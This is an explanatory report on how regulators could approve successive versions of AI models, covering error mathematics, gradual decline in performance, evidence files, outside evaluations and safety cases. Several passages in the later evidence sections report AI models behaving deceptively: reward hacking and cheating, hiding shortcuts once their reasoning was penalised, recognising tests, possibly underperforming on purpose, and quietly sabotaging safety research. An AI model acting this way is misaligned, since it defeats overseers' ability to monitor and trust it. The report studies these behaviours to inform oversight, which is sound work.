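A dated snapshot name identifies a model more exactly than a product name does. When OpenAI pointed the short names of several audio and video models to newer snapshots in January, customers could still request the older ones by date. An approval-list entry that used a snapshot name would rule out most unannounced changes to the weights. But it would not cover the system prompt, tools or safeguards, which developers can change without issuing a new snapshot.

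## Mathematical models of approving successive versions

A regulator that judges every version carefully can still do badly over a year, because delays and small errors add up. Economists and statisticians have worked out much of the mathematics for drugs and medical software, and some of it also applies to AI.

### Two errors and a decision rule

An authority with a permission list can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one, and an authority with a duty list can omit a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* gives drug examples of both kinds of error. Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. As an example of excessive caution, a critic of the FDA estimated that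 the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that this estimate was not based on a rigorous method.

Regulators approved the beta-blocker late rather than refusing it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence, and in that model a good drug is always approved eventually. Eventual approval is of little use to an AI developer, who may have replaced the version by then.

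The simplest rule is to approve a version when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Let q be the probability that the version is safe, B the benefit if it is safe and H the harm if it is dangerous. The authority should approve when qB > (1 − q)H, or equivalently when q > H/(B + H). If H is nine times B, the authority needs to be more than 90% sure that the version is safe. Nobody can measure B and H precisely for a general-purpose model, but an authority that requires 99% certainty is in effect assuming that H is 99 times B.

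### When another test is worth the delay

The authority can also wait and test more. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the classic solution to the problem of when to stop testing. The decision-maker approves the product once confidence in it rises above an upper limit, rejects it if confidence falls below a lower limit, and keeps testing in between.

Suppose version 2 of the imaginary model Larch will be current for six weeks. If it is safe, it brings one unit of benefit a week, and if it is dangerous, it does nine units of harm a week. The authority starts 85% sure that it is safe. Each test takes a week and passes 95% of safe versions but 20% of dangerous ones. The authority rejects the version if it fails any test.

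| Tests before approval | Weeks left on the market | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −3.0 |
| One | 5 | 2.7 |
| Two | 4 | 2.9 |
| Three | 3 | 2.2 |

With two tests, the chance that the version is safe and passes both is 0.85 × 0.95², or 0.767. The chance that it is dangerous and passes both is 0.15 × 0.2², or 0.006. The net benefit is therefore 0.767 − 9 × 0.006 = 0.713 a week, or 2.9 over four weeks. A third test would prevent little further harm, because so few dangerous versions pass the first two, and it would take another week and reject some safe versions. If a dangerous version did 99 units of harm a week, three tests would be best, and no one could use the version for the first half of its life.

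The example spreads the harm evenly over time, so a delay reduces harm as well as benefit. If one early attack could do most of the damage, the case for testing would be somewhat stronger.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

Wald's decision-maker pays for the tests and makes the decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits these roles. A company pays for the research and profits from approval even if the product is bad, while a regulator decides whether to approve it but pays nothing. The paper compares three arrangements.

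If the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches the regulator's cut-off. Suppose that half of all models are safe, the cut-off is a 90% chance that the model is safe, and testing is free and instant. The company can then get 56% of its models approved (0.5/0.9), including all the safe ones, and one in ten of the approved models is dangerous. The regulator gains nothing from the testing, because at exactly 90% approving a model is no better for it than refusing.

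If the regulator can always ask for more evidence, it asks for too much, because the company pays for it. The company responds by giving up earlier on products with poor first results, including some good products.

The regulator can instead commit to a standard before research starts. Henry and Ottaviani show that it should choose a lower standard than it would demand case by case, because that keeps the company testing for longer. Both the regulator and the company do better than under open-ended demands. This is a good argument for publishing the pass mark for an AI list and not raising it during a review.

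A committed standard is best when research is free and delay does no harm, but a single application is better when research is expensive enough, even though it lets through more bad products. This comparison counts the company's profit as part of the public benefit, which an authority worried about attacks on hospitals may not want to do.

This theory assumes that test results are public. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the company saw the results privately, as long as it could prove what it had found and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. AI developers can easily break that last condition by running a test many times in an afternoon and submitting the best result, so an authority would need a record of every run.

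Carpenter and Ting add that the company usually knows more than the regulator from the start. In their game, a company can run up to two public experiments before it submits the product or gives up. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products but often cannot tell good products from those just below its standard.

Carpenter and Ting's game also predicts which firms' bad products are most likely to be approved. After short testing, wrongly approved products should come more often from firms that can test cheaply, which are usually large. Firms with high testing costs are tempted to submit weak products early, so the regulator is stricter with them. After long testing, the pattern reverses, because a firm that keeps paying for expensive experiments seems to believe in its product. Carpenter and Ting found support for this pattern in FDA drug approvals, but only under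 particular conditions. If it holds for AI, regulators who review models for only a few weeks would wrongly approve those from the largest developers most often.

### How long the newest version waits

If a review takes L days and a new version arrives every T days, the newest version is awaiting approval for a fraction min(1, L/T) of the time. The table shows this fraction for the typical intervals measured in 2026 and for Larch.

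| Time between versions | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days (typical for one company) | 100% | 100% |
| 42 days (Larch) | 71% | 100% |
| 66 days (typical for one product line) | 45% | 100% |

Intervals between real releases are uneven, which changes the result. Gemini Flash had gaps of 63, 23 and 20 days between versions. With a 30-day review, the newest version would have been awaiting approval for 30, 23 and 20 of those days, or 69% of the time. The formula gives 85% if T is the average gap.

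A result of 100% means that customers never have the newest version, but it doesn't show how far behind they are. If the authority reviews several versions at once and each review takes 90 days, Larch's customers are on average 90/42, or about two, versions behind, but they still get a new one every six weeks. If it reviews versions one at a time in order of arrival, it finishes four of the roughly nine that arrive each year, so the queue keeps growing. It would do better to skip to the newest version each time it finishes a review.

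If a duty list applies to a version only once an entry names it, the same formula gives the share of time when no duties apply to the newest version.

### Small error rates over many versions

Consider an unsafe version that has a 5% chance of passing review. If a developer submits 12 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − η)^G, for G versions that each pass with probability η.

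If tests miss an unsafe version 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one of 12 unsafe versions is about 46%. If only one version in ten is unsafe, the chance of approving an unsafe version over 12 versions falls to about 6%. Independence is doubtful, however. If all 12 versions share a fault, and the tests either catch it every time or miss it every time, the chance of approving any of them may stay near 5%, but a miss would mean approving all 12.

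Developers also learn from failed reviews, which can make matters worse than the formula suggests. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an AI system behaves correctly on every stored test case and wrongly on everything else. They recommend that the reviewer generate new test cases only after freezing each version.

Their remedy for accumulated error is to limit the risk to 5% for the whole series of versions, rather than 5% for each one. Version number r is allowed a fraction 6/(π²r²) of that total. The allowed risk is about 3% for the first version, 0.8% for the second and 0.02% for the twelfth, and the sum never exceeds 5%, however many versions follow. The extra testing is manageable. An authority that sees no failures needs 348 test cases to show that the first version fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and 843 to show the same for the twelfth.

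Sun and colleagues tried this on two AI systems that analyse data, one for studies comparing drug products and one for experiments on a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update in each of ten rounds, and they repeated the process 20 times. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With no checks, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug system and 18.3% for the shopping one. With the budget and new test cases, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that an ideal reviewer would have allowed. A rule that accepted any update that detected real effects better did worst, with the shopping system's false-positive rate reaching 82% in one run.

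The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases the reviewer simulates, and it assumes that a version cannot detect whether it is being tested or is in real use.

### Gradual decline

A series of versions can also get worse without any mistake by the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer allows each new version to be up to two percentage points worse than the one before. Ten approvals then permit a loss of 20 points, so a program that found 92% of lung nodules could end up finding 72%. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". The expected loss is smaller than 20 points because a version that is two points worse will usually fail a well-designed test. But a version that is one point worse will often pass if the test is large, and ten such versions in a row would lower the detection rate by ten points.

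Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval policies for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, running each scenario 50 times. To pass, an update had to improve at least one of two measures without worsening the other by more than five points. The measures were sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

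In one scenario, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

| Policy | Rule for updates | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
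| Fixed | Approve none | 79% | 70% |
| Blind | Approve all | No better than guessing | 71% |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Baseline | Compare with the original version | 78% | 75% |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 78% | 80% |
| BABR | Like BAC, but proven improvements earn a larger error budget | 78% | 80% |

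Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates that each passed its test but together lost seven points. With a fixed reference and a two-point margin, no approved version can be more than two points worse than the original, however many updates came before it.

In the other scenario, the software had improved a lot on the original, so later versions could lose much of that gain and still pass a comparison with the fixed reference. BAC avoids both problems because a new version must also hold up against the best earlier one. However, in a scenario where every update was a real improvement of four points, BAC's caution lowered average sensitivity over the whole period to 75%, compared with 79% under Blind.

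BAC limits bad approvals only within a moving window, which was 15 rounds long in these simulations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. If reviews were two years apart, Larch would go through about 17 versions between them.

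The simulations mostly assume that patients stay the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier protections against bio-creep depend on this assumption. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change, BAC ended with software that scored 63%, while the original would have scored 77%. People's use of a general-purpose model changes constantly, so an authority would have to rerun the reference version on current questions. It would need a working copy of that version long after the developer had retired it.

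China's medical regulator has a rule of this kind for AI devices. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change, which needs a new submission, if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Small updates therefore don't change the version used for comparison, but a new registration does. However, the difference must be statistically significant, and a small test set will often fail to show one, so a maker that tests less is less likely to have to apply. Under a non-inferiority test, the maker would instead have to show that the update is not unacceptably worse, and an update tested on too little data would fail.

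Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes a comparison with a reference model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers need not publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, the same gradual decline could occur.

### Comparing two versions of a language model

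*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tries to reduce the number of answers people must mark to make such comparisons. Two versions can differ in accuracy only on questions they answer differently, so if they disagree on 1% of questions, the new version can be at most one percentage point less accurate. This limit can be established without marking any answers, and 56% of harmless updates in the experiments passed this way. When marking was needed, the method required a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 for ordinary sampling. The experiments used small language models, and the theory does not cover open-ended answers that somebody has to judge.

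In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) examined whether updates change only what the developer intends, as a predetermined change control plan assumes. The developer declares before training which kinds of question the update should affect, and any changed answer outside that area counts as leakage. When Usama and Qadir trained models on a new subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell within the declared area. Average scores understated the leakage. After medical and legal updates to two models, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there had switched between right and wrong.

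Leakage fell below 5% when Usama and Qadir also trained the new version to copy the old one's decisions on other questions. This worked for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended chat, where no update passed. In chat, processing the same questions in different groups changed the substance of 11% to 21% of answers even when the model was unchanged.

### Rare harms and imperfect tests

Margins measured in percentage points are nearly useless for rare harms. Suppose that one version gives real help with an attack in one conversation out of 100,000, and its successor does so in one out of 1,000. The failure rate has grown a hundredfold, but the average safety score has fallen by only about 0.1 points, well within a two-point margin. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, an authority would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. Testers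 can find failures sooner by concentrating on dangerous requests, but the results then don't measure the rate in ordinary use.

More testing also cannot reveal dangers that the authority's tests are unable to detect. Suppose that 15% of versions are dangerous and that 1% of those would pass every test the authority has. Even if all safe versions pass, the authority can be at most 99.8% sure that a version that has passed is safe. If the possible harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit, the decision rule requires 99.99% certainty, so the authority should refuse every version until it has better tests or the developer has reduced the possible harm.

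Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as final. But a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so an authority could approve it with less certainty and keep watching it. Approval is final once a developer has published a model's weights.

In medical software, a higher score is always better, so a rule that only checks whether a new version has become worse makes sense. Under such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump on a hacking test would have counted as an improvement. For dangerous abilities, an authority would need a fixed maximum score as well as a limit on how far scores may fall.

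## Test results, safety cases and audits as evidence for listing a model

To enforce a limit on dangerous abilities, an authority has to measure them, but it would need more than test scores. A full file on a model would identify the version and cover its intended uses, tests of its dangerous abilities and safeguards, training records, the security of its weights, past incidents and a plan for monitoring after release.

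Developers already write much of this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and access for trusted users, and assesses the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. A permission list would mainly change the timing, by requiring the evidence before release. In 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, as Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

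### Which version, and for what use

The test results in the file have to come from the version the company will sell. Developers often test unfinished snapshots, so each result should come with digital fingerprints of everything the testers used. If these match the version for sale, that shows the authority that the results apply to it, but doesn't show that it is safe.

A model's intended uses determine which tests matter. A model that summarises contracts inside a law firm needs fewer tests than one that lets anybody run programs. The file should state who gets the model, which tools it has and whether the company will publish the weights.

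A permission list should also cover the use of models inside the company that developed them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A list that applies only to models on sale would not cover Model 2.

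### Evidence for duties and evidence for permission

A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt or tool. An authority with a duty list can therefore act on one convincing success. Before adding a model to a permission list, an authority needs evidence that the model cannot do serious harm or that something reliably stops it, which is much harder to get.

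In June, the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reports that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve. That would be ample evidence for a duty list, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

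A model that fails all 38 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate as high as 7.6% on such tasks, at 95% confidence. Even a 5% success rate gives an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and attackers can usually make that many.

If a model has a dangerous ability, the case for permitting it depends on its safeguards. Testers spend days or weeks trying to get past them, but the result shows only how well the safeguards resist the attacks the testers thought of. The US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release before Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak.

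Test results for a safeguard also apply only while the safeguard is switched on. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed it earlier. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, but comparing the number of chats they had checked with the total would have.

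### Why a low score can mislead

The most common reason that test results misrepresent a model's abilities is weak testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the model can do, and that request limits may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. A model scores zero on a weapon-design test whether it refuses or doesn't know how. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse to measure ability, and the normal product to measure the safeguards.

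Tests also become too easy. By August, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, as ai.rud.is notes. In February the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated a field. Much of this evidence appeared only after release, so an authority deciding whether to permit the model would not have had it.

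Sometimes the right test does not exist yet when a model launches. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its answer. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that nobody knew this at launch because the benchmark came later. A model with this ability might be able to hide its plans from people who monitor its reasoning.

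Some models also recognise that someone may be testing or watching them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, has published excerpts of such reasoning. In one, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone would find out, concludes that they would, and decides to obey. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded only that the model obeyed. In another, a model given an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model recognised tests of chemical and biological knowledge or deliberately did badly on them.

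METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks METR used on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but the reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR expected to need considerable further work to keep this approach useful as models improved. It also works only if models write candidly in their reasoning, which training can change.

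### What training records add

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an error in a training run at Google. Google penalises models for "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good grade without completing the task properly. In this run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run with a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty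 was probably the cause.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The finished model's answers would not have revealed the cause either. An authority should ask whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the written reasoning, because clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour if it did. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

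Training records can also show whether test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the test score, and whether the developer filtered out dangerous material. The records have to include the original logs, because a summary will leave out any mistake the developer has not noticed. But even complete logs cannot show how the model will behave in use, so the authority still has to test it.

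### Security, incidents and monitoring

An authority can have a dangerous model switched off only while the developer controls every copy. Inspectors can check who can copy the weights and how the company would detect a theft. Their findings are valid for the day of the inspection but can cover several versions that the company stores the same way.

A new version has no incident history of its own, so the authority has to use its predecessors' history. Official records are limited. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so the authority would mostly depend on the developer's own list. An empty list may mean that the developer is careful or that it doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic's disclosure of the contractor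 chats is at least evidence that someone was looking.

For harms that could spread widely and would be hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting thresholds before deployment and keeping the ability to roll back a model or shut it down. A monitoring plan should specify who does the monitoring, which result triggers action and how quickly the company must respond. The authority can order a drill to test whether the shutdown mechanism works, but the drill would not show whether anyone would notice in time that a shutdown was needed.

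### Access for outside evaluators

What outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the output. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal calculations. With white-box access, they see all of those calculations and can retrain the model, which may bring out abilities it does not show when asked.

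| Level | Access | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

On a permission list, the release decision always depends on the result, so every review would be a candidate for AL3. Evaluators usually get much less than AL3 calls for. In 2025, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluations last more than 20 working days, which would take up at least four of the six weeks between versions of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections.

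METR's access to Anthropic's models has improved. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

Companies object that evaluators could leak secrets and that helping them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept both points but think ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can largely address them. As an example of the danger, they say an evaluator with a model variant that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Reviewers would need security checks of their own, especially if one office held such variants from several companies.

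### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was a speed-up just below twofold, and it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it understated how close Anthropic was to doubling its research pace.

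In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low. But it also found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The possible crossing would be a reason to act for a duty list, while the low overall risk would matter more for a permission list.

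METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9. If a law placed duties on a developer at twofold acceleration, the choice of method could decide whether those duties applied, so the law would have to specify the method in advance.

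Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An authority would have to read the unredacted file itself. The public could get a shorter version in which the authority marks every redaction and says whether its decision depended on the removed text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full text, by subpoena if necessary.

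### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Anthropic (2025) published an early example about the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the model was weak at deception in complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. It also examined particular routes to catastrophe, including one in which a model quietly does poor work on safety research. A year later, OpenAI found a mild form of that behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

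One objection to safety cases is that a developer that wants to sell a model will argue towards the conclusion it needs, and a formal layout can make a weak argument look rigorous. In its document, Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its tests of deceptive abilities, and one of the main claims depended on those tests. Small doubts also add up. If a safety case needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, there is only about a 77% chance that all five are true.

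An authority can reduce this problem by having someone else write the case against the model, and by making the developer state beforehand which results would defeat each claim. Anthropic did part of this when its internal stress-testing team drafted a critical review of the sabotage report. METR (2025) received that draft along with the unredacted report.

Critics could also object that safety cases take too long to write for models that change every few weeks. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long and a month out of date when it appeared. But much of a good case carries over to the next version. If the case lists the evidence for each claim, the developer can show which claims an update affects and keep the rest. With a single overall score, the developer would have to repeat the whole measurement.

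### Outside audits

Auditors can check whether the evidence in the file is complete and whether the company followed its own procedures, but they may not be independent of the company. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions, but a less cooperative company could use the same right to suppress an unfavorable review. An authority could prevent this by appointing the auditor itself and receiving the report directly.

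Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill see only what it chooses to show them. For example, Anthropic could decline METR's requests. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand access to a model, so auditors working for it would not need the company's goodwill.

Staffing looks like a smaller obstacle than one might expect. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Spending the same effort on each of the 44 models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between February and November 2026 would have required about 30 people working full-time. But METR studied only one kind of risk at one company, and few people can do this work.

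The harder problem is that developers can release new models before a review of earlier ones is finished. Anthropic released six more models between the August report's cut-off date and METR's review of it. Auditors could examine security, training procedures and monitoring once or twice a year, since these change more slowly than the models do. Each new version would then need only the checks specific to it.

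### Staged approval in Utah

An authority can also permit a product gradually and collect the missing evidence while the product is in use. Utah is trying this with an AI system that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

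The patient numbers are small for a safety study. If no serious error occurs in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, or about 0.6% if none occurs in 500. That may be acceptable because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Stronger drugs would need longer stages. Updating the system partway through would also mix evidence about two versions, as in the German app trials.

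General-purpose models can also be released in stages, as GPT-5.6 was when OpenAI offered it to selected customers first. As with Tesla's record in the Netherlands, trouble-free use is weaker evidence about rare, severe harms than about common ones. Knowing that vetted companies used a model for a month without carrying out a cyberattack also tells us little about what criminals would do with it.

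### A file for Larch

Suppose Larch's developer applies to put the model on a permission list that has a separate entry for each version. The authority has set a maximum score of 40% on a hacking test, which it keeps secret for the same reason the American government classified its own test. Testers use a variant of Larch that doesn't refuse requests, give it tools and let it try each task 20 times. Version 1 solves 22% of the tasks.

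The safety case for hacking depends on the model lacking the ability, while the case for biological weapons depends on the safeguards. China's pass marks mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers, so meeting them would not establish either point. Six weeks after the authority lists version 1, the developer submits version 2, which handles distressed users better and also writes better code.

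| Part of the file | Version 1 | Version 2 | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fingerprints of the weights, system prompt, settings and classifiers | Repeat | The service runs an unlisted version |
| Intended uses | Chat and coding on the developer's own servers | Reuse | Sale for other uses, or publication of the weights |
| Dangerous abilities | 22% on the hacking test; enough knowledge of biological weapons to help an attacker if the safeguards fail | Repeat in full | A better test puts the model above the ceiling |
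| Safeguards | Outside testers find no serious jailbreak in ten working days | Reuse the collection of attacks, but run them again and add new ones | A serious jailbreak that the developer cannot fix by a set deadline |
| Training records | Logs of pre-training and later training | Reuse the old logs; add those for the update | False or missing logs |
| Security of the weights | Inspection of storage and staff access | Reuse for a year if nothing has changed | Controls fail and the developer does not repair them |
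| Incident history | Incidents with earlier models | Add six weeks of version 1 | The developer concealed a serious incident |
| Monitoring plan | Weekly samples and a successful shutdown drill | Reuse; add checks on coding | Missed reports or a failed drill |

Version 2 scores 31% on the hacking test, a rise of nine points. The score is below the ceiling, but the authority's rules require outside testing after any rise of more than five points. The testers get ten working days with version 2, and officials need another week to read the results. Version 2 therefore waits three weeks to be listed, half of its time as the newest version. The European rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" might have reduced the developer's paperwork, but the rise in hacking ability would be a good reason to refuse to apply it.

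If version 2 had scored 43%, the developer could no longer have argued that the model couldn't do much harm. The developer would have had to base that part of the safety case on safeguards instead, and the authority might have listed the model only for vetted customers. Under a duty list, the same score would have been enough to add version 2 at once.

Version 1 still gives dangerous advice to people in distress. Once version 2 is listed, the authority can set a date for removing version 1 that leaves hospitals enough time to switch. If thieves copied the weights of either version, removing that version from the list would stop the developer from selling it but not the thieves from using it.

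## Expert arguments over listing models, model families or developers

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Larch releases version 3, a minor update that makes it better with spreadsheets. Larch's original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, and the update added only a thousandth of that. But the model's score on the authority's hacking test rises from 31% to 60%, above the 40% ceiling, which nobody at the company expected. Kimi K3.1 Pro made an even bigger jump in October with an equally modest change of version number.

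Experts have proposed five main ways of regulating such a model, and version 3 would fare differently under each.

| Proposal | Who decides | What version 3 triggers | What escapes | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each model | An agency, before training and release | Probably a new review | Models below the compute filter; secret use inside the company | Developers, and customers who have to wait |
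| One entry per family, with a change plan | An agency approves the plan and the developer applies it | The developer's own tests, which stop the release | Abilities the plan does not test | Developers, through repeated testing |
| Rules for the developer | Lawmakers choose which companies to cover | A report, perhaps months later | Capable models from smaller companies | A few large developers |
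| Approval of uses | A regulator for each sector | Perhaps a new check of each approved use | Criminals, who do not apply | Businesses that use AI |
| Threshold without names | Lawmakers set a number | Nothing | Capable models trained with little compute | Every developer above the number |

### Approval of each model

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the American procedure for certifying aircraft designs. A new federal agency would have to authorise each large training run before it starts. During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments, and the agency would repeat a sample of them. A model that passed would get a document stating where and how the developer may offer it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes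 similar checks before training and release, and suggests denying advanced chips to companies that refuse the checks.

Under Salvador's plan, a developer that retrains an approved model to fix a safety problem notifies the agency and normally keeps selling the model while the agency tests it. Replacing the approved model with a different one, even one derived from it, is a violation. Version 3 is not a safety repair, so it would apparently need its own approval, and the review would probably catch the rise in hacking ability. However, the developer could add a small safety fix to the update and call the entire update a repair.

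Larch might never enter the process, because Salvador's plan covers only models that developers intend to train with more than 10^26 operations. The agency could make exceptions for unusual designs, but Larch's design is ordinary. The plan was also written when new models came out less often. Salvador expected a new generation of models every one or two years, and Belfield expected each leading company to do a frontier training run once or twice a year. Those rates may still hold for the largest pre-training runs, but a typical product line got a new version about every two months in 2026, and Larch gets one every six weeks.

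In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug regulation is a good template for regulating AI. As Salvador quotes them, approval works in a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can estimate a new drug's risk to the heart from decades of records on other drugs, but no such records exist for AI models. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that companies could report false results, and that regulators would set their standards by the worst harm seen so far.

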